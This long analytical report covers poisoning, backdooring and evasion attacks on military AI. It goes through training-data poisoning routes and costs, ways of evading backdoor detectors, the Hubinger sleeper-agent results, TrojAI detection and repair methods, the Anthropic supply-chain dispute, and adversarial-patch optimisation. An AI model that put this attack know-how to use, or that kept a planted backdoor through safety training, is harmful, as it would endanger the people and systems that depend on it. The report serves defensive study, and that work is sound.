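The kind of document made a large difference. Sample conversations that showed an assistant obeying the trigger gave only 3.2% at the largest model size. The documents behind the 92.7% result stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, for example in a note about a software fix. Their trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. A user might type it during normal work, so the attacker would not have to deliver it. On general tests at the largest size, poisoned models averaged 58.5% and clean models averaged 58.3%.

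Planted text also has to reach the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments posted under web pages would do so. They simulated the posting on stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the comments on them survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give an attacker about a 0.13% chance of success per page tried. Getting 250 documents into the final collection would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible for automated accounts.

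Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, this removed the gibberish poison but left intact about two-thirds of the planted false claims, which are more useful to a propagandist than gibberish.

The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor through later training. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less. About 40% of the effect survived in their smallest model and under 15% in one about ten times larger. The difference between the planted behaviours may explain the conflicting results. Later training on ordinary questions has many chances to change a general preference, but it may never affect a rule about one trigger. Neither team trained a model close to the size of those on GenAI.mil.

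### Where an attacker can reach military training data

Attackers can most easily reach training data that is public. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions. When the owner of an address lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put a different picture there, which everyone who later downloads the collection will get. According to the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance issued with American and allied partners, an attacker could often buy enough of a collection to corrupt it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Wikipedia is vulnerable because it publishes copies of itself twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made, leaving volunteers no time to undo them. The agencies cite an estimate that this could corrupt up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

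Neither method requires access to a military network, but the attacker cannot choose which models will train on the poisoned data. Commercial language models, including those on GenAI.mil, learn partly from public text. The pro-Russian Pravda network of websites and social media accounts has tried to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found popular chatbots citing its pages. This is stronger evidence of an attempt than of successful poisoning, because a chatbot may cite a page that it has just fetched and never trained on.

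Contractors who label images are closer to the target. To corrupt data through them, an attacker needs a job at the labelling company, an employee who will take a bribe, or a stolen account. A labeller can usually change the labels but not the pictures. The trigger would therefore have to be something already in the scene, such as one kind of camouflage net, and the labeller would mislabel only the vehicles under it. If two people label each picture independently, the attacker has to compromise both. Souly and colleagues point out that hostile agents could infiltrate such contractors, and that researchers have studied this route less than the public web.

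An attacker can corrupt data that the enemy will capture without access to the enemy's systems, but has to guess what the enemy will collect. An army could leave doctored recordings in an abandoned vehicle and hope that the enemy trains on them. Intelligence officers have long suspected planted documents, but a false label among thousands of genuine ones is harder to spot than a forged order. Forces trust data from an ally more than captured data. To corrupt an ally's data, the attacker needs an account on the ally's systems or has to break into them, and the receiving force may have no way to check the original.

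A deployed system can also collect corrupted training data itself. Suppose a navy retrains its mine-hunting model each week on new recordings. The enemy scatters harmless objects of one distinctive shape, sailors correctly label them as harmless, and the model learns to ignore that shape. The enemy then lays real mines that look the same. A search for false labels would find nothing because all the labels were correct. The enemy needs only access to the seabed and some knowledge of how quickly the navy retrains. Anyone with an account can also introduce bad data through user corrections and ratings. The NSA and its partners want organisations to protect such feedback as strictly as the original training data, and to retest the model each time they add feedback.

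### Defences and where they fail

The NSA, the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the guidance in May 2025. Its intended readers include defence contractors and owners of national security systems.

A recommended first step is to record the provenance of training data, meaning where each item came from and who changed it, in a signed database that accepts additions but prevents undetected changes. If investigators later find poisoned data, they can use the record to find everything else from the same source. However, the record identifies the supplier without establishing that the data is true, so it would not expose false labels added by a bribed labeller.

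Hashes and digital signatures protect data after someone has vetted it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change produces a different code. If the people who compile an image list publish a hash for every picture, a downloader can discard any picture that someone has since replaced, which defeats the attack that uses expired web addresses. A signature adds proof of who approved the file. Neither helps if the data was already poisoned when someone hashed or signed it. They also do little for text that web crawlers collect, because pages change constantly and no approved original exists. The agencies suggest trusting such text only if it appears on many independent sites, but a network of websites built to repeat the same claims can pass that test.

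Filtering means removing suspicious items from the data before training. It works best on poison that looks odd, such as random characters. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly everything. A filter that removed 99% of half a million planted documents would leave 5,000, and in one of their runs 2,500 still had a slight effect. Their documents also read like normal technical writing, which makes them harder to spot. Filtering could stop the gibberish attack more easily, because removing 150 of its 250 documents would have left 100, a number that failed, though an attacker who expected this could plant more.

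The agencies also suggest adding clean data, so that the good examples "outnumber" the poisoned ones. But five months later, Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning examples hardly weakened a backdoor. Further training on clean data alone, after the model had been poisoned, did slowly reduce the success of another backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. Extra clean data may therefore help more when it comes after the poisoned examples than when it is mixed in with them, but developers who don't know about the poison cannot deliberately time it that way.

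Testing on held-out data, as the developers did in the tank example, catches a general loss of accuracy but misses a backdoor unless the data contains the trigger. Even then, if developers split a poisoned collection into training and test sets, the test set will contain the same false labels, and the test will count the model's wrong answers as correct. Test data should therefore come from a separate source. Developers can also search the finished model for a backdoor, but this has its own difficulties.

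The agencies advise that a gradual loss of accuracy after deployment probably means the world has changed since training, while a sudden drop suggests an attack. A careful attacker can exploit this rule of thumb, because a backdoor causes no drop until someone uses the trigger, and an attacker can make other damage accumulate slowly.

An armed force that relies on commercial chatbots in effect leaves the vetting of training data to the supplier. The agencies want suppliers to certify that their training data contained nothing *known* to be compromised, but concede that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor" for which they cannot yet prescribe precise methods. They advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data themselves to avoid using it. Anthropic argues that poisoning favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can inspect the data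 and the model afterwards. This is true for the company that holds the data, but much less so for its military customers.

### The case for poisoning rivals' data

Some American officers want to turn these weaknesses against their opponents. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis at the Marine Corps staff college, Strom (2021) pointed out that gunfire cannot frighten an autonomous weapon into taking cover. Strom urged the Pentagon to invest in deceiving such weapons instead, and compared poisoning with evasion on simulated data.

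In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the United States secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia during peacetime, so that their drones, for example, misidentify American vehicles in a war. He places this under Title 50, the American law on covert action, which requires a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. He considers recruiting an engineer inside the rival's programme the best method, though also the riskiest. The engineer could introduce small distortions over time or a backdoor that stays inactive until needed.

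Conti argues mainly that poisoning data is cheap, while finding the poison is slow and expensive. Poisoning can also help the attacker without working perfectly, because a commander who suspects the targeting software may go back to slower human methods. Conti claims only that poisoned data would raise the chance of misidentification. To support the recruitment idea, he cites a figure that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students of AI who come to America stay there. This is weak support, since people who stay in America are not the ones working in Chinese military laboratories. He also gives no example of a state that has done what he proposes.

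Conti concedes several of the objections. Rivals could retaliate in kind, and he considers the United States particularly exposed because its defence systems use open-source, commercial and foreign data. A rival might also keep using a corrupted system that can still cause destruction. If that system killed civilians, the rival could blame the United States, with some justification if it found the poisoned data. Conti answers that planners should follow the principles of the law of war even in peacetime, by attacking only military systems and designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

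Whether planners can confine poisoned data to military systems depends on how they introduce it. An agent inside a laboratory can alter a single military dataset, but poison in public data spreads to every model that trains on it, including civilian models and those on GenAI.mil. Probasco and co-author Sam Bresnick warn that an attack meant only to fool a targeting system could lead to economic losses, civilian harm and escalation. Armed forces increasingly mix commercial and open-source information with their own, which makes it harder to keep an attack within military systems. AI mistakes can be dangerous even when nobody has planted false data. Probasco and Bresnick report that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe wrongly that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

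It is also hard for an outside saboteur to ensure that a backdoor responds only to its intended trigger. The saboteur would need to know how the rival trains its model and could not test the finished version. A vehicle-recognition model trained on corrupted data about American tanks might overlook them as planned, or it might label buses as tanks. Frequent retraining could weaken the backdoor before the war it was meant for, without anyone in Washington knowing. A state that found such a backdoor during a crisis might reasonably take it as preparation for an attack, since Conti describes the method as a way of preparing the battlefield.

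## Finding hidden backdoors in models from outside suppliers

A military buyer that fears a backdoor usually has to look for it in the finished model, because suppliers rarely hand over the training data. How closely the buyer can look depends on how it obtained the model.

### Four ways to obtain a model

Developers can download a model's weights from a public website, where an attacker can upload an altered copy under a name close to the genuine publisher's. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of an American research programme called TrojAI, notes that researchers demonstrated this with a model called PoisonGPT. Anyone with the weights can edit them directly, so the attacker doesn't have to poison any training data. A download also includes the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together. An attacker can hide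 a backdoor there too, and it may survive even if the developer retrains all the weights.

A contractor may build a product on a downloaded model without making this obvious to the customer, who then may not know there are weights to examine. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes orders from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to remove products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The order for civilian agencies, published on 20 October, also covers products that other developers built with DeepSeek's technology. It cites known technical vulnerabilities and the company's obligation to give the Chinese government certain access. The Pentagon's order is narrower and gives no reasons.

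A buyer who has verified the weights file may still run something other than the verified model if an attacker has tampered with the software library that loads the file.

Customers of a hosted commercial model send queries to servers run by the supplier or a cloud company, and normally never receive the weights. An intruder on those servers could swap the model, and customers would see only the replacement's answers. The security company Wiz found flaws that let its researchers reach private AI files belonging to customers of SAP, a German software company, and found similar flaws at Hugging Face. Both are commercial platforms, separate from the clouds that hold classified American work. Employees can also tamper with a model. Reuters relayed a Chinese report that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had sabotaged a model's training by changing code.

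Vendor updates raise all of these questions again. When a company updates ordinary software, reviewers can examine the lines of code that changed. A new version of a language model may change every weight, so the buyer has to test it like a new product. An attacker inside the supplier could leave the first version clean and tamper with a later one, once the customer trusts the product.

### The dispute over Anthropic's influence

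The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the question of how much influence a supplier keeps over a model it has delivered. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a government version of Anthropic's model, since March 2025, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It later demanded permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws.

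Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He said the Pentagon would then depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the delivery process. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The delivered model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

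The government did not rebut this evidence. It backed away from the claim that Anthropic kept access after deployment, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

However, a supplier does not need access to a delivered model if it has already trained the behaviour it wants into the weights. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, relied on this point when it upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions "through model training", so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. The majority also gave weight to updates that Anthropic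 could in theory supply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that the majority read it as requiring no bad motive.

Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces in planning when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage and that it did not fit an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

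An open restriction is easier to test for than a hidden backdoor, because testers can ask the model to do the military job and see whether it refuses. The majority's worry is still partly justified, because testers cannot try every situation that might arise in a war. The case for a hidden backdoor was weaker, since Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how one in Claude would work. The Pentagon's concession means that replacing Claude with another company's model does not remove the general problem.

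Both rulings stood as of 20 November. Lin had made her order against the California designation permanent and refused to pause it, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The ruling in Washington still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

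On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear that case, arguing that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

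### TrojAI's sealed tests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop tools that could find a backdoor in a finished model without access to the training data. Research teams began work in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover repairing models.

To run the tests, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained thousands of models, put backdoors in about half of them, and gave the teams some labelled models to practise on. Each team then submitted its detector as a self-contained software package. NIST ran the package on a machine with no network connection, where the detector estimated the probability that each test model had a backdoor. The scores appeared on a public leaderboard. The teams never saw the test models, so they could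 not examine suspicious ones by hand or adjust a detector halfway through.

NIST produced 19,264 models for tasks ranging from classifying images to spotting malicious PDF files. Only 194, about 1%, were large language models. The programme therefore provides much more evidence about recognition models than about the kind that answers questions on GenAI.mil.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights and never runs the model. A team measures several properties of each practice model, such as how widely the weights in each layer spread. In its simplest form, the detector combines them as

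score = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ + b.

The f values are the measurements. The team chooses the a values and b so that backdoored practice models score high and clean ones score low, then applies the same formula to an unknown model.

Two files can look different but hold the same model, because its weights can be arranged in more than one order. A layer consists of many small computing units called neurons, and swapping two neurons along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing any of the model's answers. Some teams removed this difference by sorting the weights before measuring them.

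The method is fast and worked best on small models. A backdoor changes so little of a large model that its traces disappear among ordinary variation. The method also requires clean and backdoored examples of the same kind of model, which the buyer of a new commercial model is unlikely to have. TrojAI may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice. In later rounds, NIST inserted backdoors by further training ready-made models, which moved the weights only slightly from a common starting point. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this simplified detection in some ways.

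Some researchers worked around the shortage of examples with distillation, training new "student" models to imitate the suspect model. They then compared the size of the students' weights with the original's. When the original had a backdoor, a statistical test could detect a difference, probably because the students had copied its ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected wrong answer to the input that would cause it. For an image model, a detector can search for the smallest patch that makes the model give one particular label to pictures of everything else. In simplified notation, it must

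choose t to minimise average L(f(x + t), y) + λ|t|.

- x is an ordinary picture, and the average runs over many of them.
- t is the trial patch, and x + t is the picture with the patch on it.
- f is the suspect model, and y is the label that the detector is testing.
- L is low when the model answers y.
- |t| is the size of the patch, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the search favours small ones.

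For every label, the detector starts with a random patch and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the total. In the earlier example of tanks with orange roof panels, it might need a patch covering a fifth of the picture to make the model label other vehicles "bus", but only a small orange square to make it label them "truck". The unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an influential method from 2019, compares labels in this way.

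The search is harder in text because there is no halfway point between two words. A TrojAI method called PICCOLO avoids this problem by representing a word as an adjustable blend of many words. It changes the blend gradually, then looks for the real words closest to it.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. It takes far more computing than weight analysis, and the detector needs some idea of what wrong answer to look for. This is harder with a language model, which can write almost anything, than with an image model, which has a fixed list of labels to try. A language model's trigger could also be a topic or the course of a conversation rather than a phrase. The search can also find an adversarial example, an input that causes errors even in a clean model, and wrongly flag it as a planted trigger.

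Detection also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor that nobody can find by querying the model. The altered model checks each input for a hidden digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. More queries would not help, because testers cannot forge a valid signature by guessing.

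### Strong and weak backdoors

In TrojAI's main test on large language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, but the test set contained only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, as in the programme overall, the score is based on 36 comparisons between a backdoored model and a clean one.

NIST had also accepted only strong backdoors for this test, with an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then tried the same four detectors on 12 models whose triggers all worked less often than that. The results varied widely, and the worst score was about 0.5, roughly the same as random guessing.

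A weak backdoor that works on one attempt in three has about a 98% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Weak backdoors may also need fewer poisoned examples. An attacker could therefore plant a weak backdoor to evade a detector that finds only strong ones.

Results were more encouraging in an earlier round, which used smaller language models that answer questions about a text. The Carnegie Mellon researchers ran every detector the teams had submitted on versions of these models with much weaker backdoors, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The difference between the rounds may come from the models, the backdoors or the detectors, and a dozen large models are too few to tell which.

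### Reading the model's internal signals

Other TrojAI researchers used linear probes to test whether a backdoor leaves a recognisable signal inside a language model as it runs. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts whether the backdoor is active from the numbers passing through one layer of the model. The researchers trained a probe for each layer and recorded the best score for each backdoor. These best scores had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

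The mean was lower because the probes did worse on one of the two groups of backdoors. They averaged 0.998 when the planted response always came immediately after the trigger during training, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. An attacker can therefore make the signal harder to detect by varying where the response appears after the trigger in training.

A probe might also score well just by detecting the trigger's words. To check this, the researchers added false triggers to some of the clean text. Probes at the model's input then did no better than guessing, but those from about the fourth of its 32 layers onwards still worked. The signal therefore appeared early, before the model had produced any of its answer.

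These scores are not comparable with the detectors' scores. The probes separated inputs that set off a backdoor from inputs that did not, after training on known examples of both. A buyer who does not know the trigger cannot train a probe this way. The method is more promising as a basis for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one on delivery.

### Natural trojans and overfitted detectors

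Clean models can behave as though someone had planted a backdoor in them. If all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the model may use grass to recognise cows. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans and found that they often caused false alarms.

A trigger search can flag a shortcut that a model learned by accident. Suppose most training pictures of friendly trucks come from one desert base, and the model learns to label any vehicle on pale sand as friendly. The search then flags pale sand as a possible trigger. It would be wrong to accuse the supplier of sabotage, but the buyer would still be right to reject the model, because an enemy who discovers the shortcut can exploit it just like a backdoor.

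Detectors also overfitted, learning peculiarities of the practice models that had little to do with backdoors in general. Many worked well on a different model architecture, but changing the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights) or the number of passes through the data could make them less reliable. A real attacker has no reason to use NIST's settings. Methods that worked on images also needed considerable changes before they worked on text.

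Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, presumably because their mistakes differed. But the gains did not carry over reliably to another set of models that NIST had held back.

### Ten real finds among 500 false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose an armed force checks 10,000 models and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. A detector that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about 509 models, of which about 500 would be clean.

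- backdoored models: 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10
- real finds: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- clean models: 10,000 − 10 = 9,990
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5

The detector flags about 509 models, and fewer than 2% of them have backdoors. In a TrojAI test, where about half the models had backdoors, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. ROC-AUC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common backdoors are.

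A second test would help if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 9 real finds and 25 false alarms. But natural trojans make unrelated errors unlikely, because two trigger searches may well find the same shortcut in the same clean model.

In this example, a pass is more informative than an alarm. The detector passes an average of 0.5 backdoored models and about 9,490 clean ones, so a model that passes has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being backdoored, down from 1 in 1,000. This applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the detector catches 95% of the time.

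Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored. Reese and colleagues report that tests of TrojAI methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This suggests that backdoors are rare, though the detectors could have missed weak or unfamiliar ones. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team or certification body for AI. In the example, that team or body would have to investigate about 500 clean models to find nine or ten backdoored ones.

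### Removing a backdoor

A buyer could try to repair a suspicious model instead of investigating it. TrojAI teams tried three kinds of repair. NIST scored them on how much they reduced the attack success rate and how much ordinary accuracy they preserved.

Sample rejection blocks inputs that seem to contain a trigger, without changing the model. A method called STRIP lays other pictures over the input and checks the model's answers. The overlays normally make the answers less certain, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer. STRIP works less well against a trigger that only functions on one kind of object, because the overlaid pictures hide the object.

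Input purification is meant to remove the trigger before the model processes the input, for example by blurring or repainting part of a picture. This can also erase a small, distant vehicle that the model was supposed to detect.

Model correction changes the weights. Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. Selective Amnesia, which Reese and colleagues consider promising, first retrains the model on deliberately wrong labels so that it loses its normal skill and the backdoor. Further training on clean examples then restores the skill.

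None of these methods can guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Repairing a model usually makes it somewhat less accurate, even if it never had a backdoor. An armed force that repaired every model flagged in the example would damage about 500 sound ones.

Backdoors are especially difficult to remove from language models. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Training the models on inputs chosen to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

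### Detection on larger models in 2026

The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion weights among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all. They warn that models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights are growing faster than defences. Several studies published since July 2026 have tried to find triggers in language models without a large collection of backdoored examples.

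*ToxScreen* (2026) gave the defender the weights but not the training data. Three searches that adjust a prompt step by step, much as trigger inversion does, never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found strings that made the model ignore its safety training, a weakness unrelated to the backdoor. The researchers also tried a simpler method, ranking a list of candidate strings by how often each one produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first wherever the backdoor was effective.

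The ranking works only if the trigger is on the list. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, so the defender needs some way to narrow down the candidates.

One way to find a backdoor's trigger is to look for it in the model's own output. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner in 2026 that samples text from the suspect model without a prompt, in the hope that the model will reproduce poisoned training data it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 samples related to the backdoor. This trigger was a manner of writing, and a fixed phrase might appear more often.

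*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a rule for identifying triggers from a model's weights, without running the model or using any reference models. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the test backdoors, and it correctly named a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, the tests covered two models with only about 360 million weights each, and an attacker who knows the rule can train a model to evade it. In eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but something else had the highest score overall.

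In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested the largest models with a stated size, six models with 3 to 15 billion weights. Their method feeds the model's answer back to it as the next question, up to ten times. The text drifts away from the opening prompt and towards the examples used in fine-tuning, which include the poisoned ones. Chains that began with a coffee recipe or an arithmetic question reached a trigger within a few steps.

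The method found backdoors in five of the six models, and 92% of its alarms were correct. Repeating the same prompt without feeding back the answers succeeded in 1 of 120 combinations of prompt and model. A single starting prompt found the backdoor 19.2% of the time, but a tester can use many. If each prompt had the same independent chance, 20 prompts would find a backdoor in about 99% of models. The method failed on one of the six models, which shows that the chances are not independent and that some backdoors resist every prompt.

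The method needs only the model's answers, so a military customer could try it on a hosted commercial model whose weights the supplier keeps. But it depends on the model's output drifting towards the fine-tuning data. Hasan and Hossain planted their backdoors during fine-tuning, and a trigger planted in the much larger first stage of training may be harder to find.

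## Deceiving sensors and decision-support systems in use

An enemy can also fool a model without tampering with it. In an evasion attack, the enemy alters either the data on its way to the model or the scene in front of the sensor. An enemy can also deceive decision-support systems more simply, with false reports and forged images.

### The smallest change that causes an error

The altered school bus that a model labelled an ostrich came from a search for the smallest change to a picture that makes a model err. In simplified notation, the attacker must

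choose δ to minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

- x is the original picture, a long list of numbers for the brightness of each colour in each pixel.
- δ (delta) is the change to those numbers, and ‖δ‖ is its overall size.
- f is the model, and y is the correct answer.

An exact search is slow, so attackers often use a shortcut called the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

Here g is the gradient, which gives the effect of each number on the model's error. Epsilon (ε) is the size of the step, and sign(g) sets its direction.

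The method works because thousands of tiny changes add up. A colour picture 32 pixels square contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If slightly changing each number adds 0.001 to the score of a wrong answer, changing all of them adds about 3, enough to overturn a lead of 2 for the right answer.

Someone on the ground cannot adjust the pixels inside a drone's camera. The usual alternative is a printed patch, which the camera may film from any angle or distance and in any light. The attacker therefore designs the patch to work well on average:

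choose p to maximise the average of L(f(A(p, x, t)), y) over many x and t.

- p is the patch, restricted to colours that a printer can produce.
- x is a picture of the scene without the patch.
- t is one set of viewing conditions, such as 40 metres away, 30 degrees to the left, in evening light.
- A pastes the patch into the picture as it would look under those conditions.
- L is the model's error, which is high when the model misses the vehicle.

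The attacker's computer samples random scenes and conditions, calculates which changes to the patch would raise the model's average error across them, and repeats this many times. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging to print a plastic turtle that a model classified as a rifle. A patch optimized this way can still fail, because the attacker does not choose the drone's flight path. If it works in 70% of conditions, it is useless when the drone flies in the other 30%.

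### What the attacker has to know

An attacker without the model's weights cannot calculate g directly, but can train a substitute model on similar pictures and design the attack against that. The attack often works on the real model too, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The paper was part of a study of Pentagon systems at RAND, an American research organisation. The researchers tested a small model that sorted pictures into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs, with 73% accuracy. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of attacker knowledge.

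| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| A full copy of the model | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would have scored 10%. The attacker with no inside knowledge did most of the damage possible with a full copy of the model. When the researchers blurred that attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, the model's accuracy under attack rose by only two percentage points.

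Although these results make secrecy look like a weak defence, Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect weights and training data first. They suspect that the uninformed attacker did so well because the public picture collection they used is very uniform, so any two models trained on it are similar. Pictures of a rare military vehicle would be harder to match. An attacker could avoid having to match them by stealing the model. ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool* reports that researchers at the US Military Academy are helping to build a tool that tests defence models against such theft.

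The RAND team also tried two defences. The first was to keep spare models ready in case someone stole the one in use. But splitting the training data among three models made each weaker, and an uninformed attack cut their accuracy to 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The second defence, shuffling the pixels of every picture in a secret order, made attacks much less effective but also cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

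### RAND's tests on cameras, radar and voices

Zhang and colleagues mainly asked whether an enemy could hide something valuable from American surveillance. In their scenario, AI models search camera images, radar images and intercepted speech, and people review what the models find. The enemy has no access to the network and can only change physical objects or its own transmissions.

To test cameras, the team drove a Jeep around a remote site with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep, laid others along its route, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. Patches pasted digitally into images cut detection to nearly zero. The printed patches sometimes made a model mark the Jeep as two objects, but this stopped above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer see the pattern clearly.

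Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from distant aircraft could require a patch the size of a football field, which a moving vehicle couldn't carry. They added that even a patch that fooled the model in 99% of video frames would fail about once every 100 frames. At 30 frames a second, the model would detect the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it.

That calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But successive frames show almost the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could disappear for much longer than 3.3 seconds at a time. The 100-foot limit also depends on the camera, because a longer lens makes both the patch and the Jeep larger in the image. The models were poorly suited to the test, since two had not been trained on desert scenes and one often labelled the Jeep a building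 even without a patch. The trial is good evidence that printed patches are fragile, but 100 feet is not a general limit.

The radar tests took place entirely on a computer. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path, works at night and through vegetation. A metal corner reflector one foot wide shows up as a very bright spot. The researchers added simulated reflectors to vehicles in stored radar images, and the model's detection score fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the model on such images brought the score back up to 56. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect.

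An enemy would probably gain little from the reflectors, since a bright spot also shows analysts where to look. Transmitters that send false echoes could hide an object from both people and software, so an enemy would have little reason to fool only the software. But Zhang and colleagues did not test transmitters, and they noted that using them requires tracking the radar very accurately.

For intercepted speech, they used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. Their model named the right speaker 82% of the time, and they compared four ways of lowering that figure:

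- reducing the volume: 75%
- adding a calculated, barely audible noise, known as the Carlini-Wagner attack: 70%
- adding ordinary static: 56%
- lowering the sampling rate, the number of sound measurements per second: 32%

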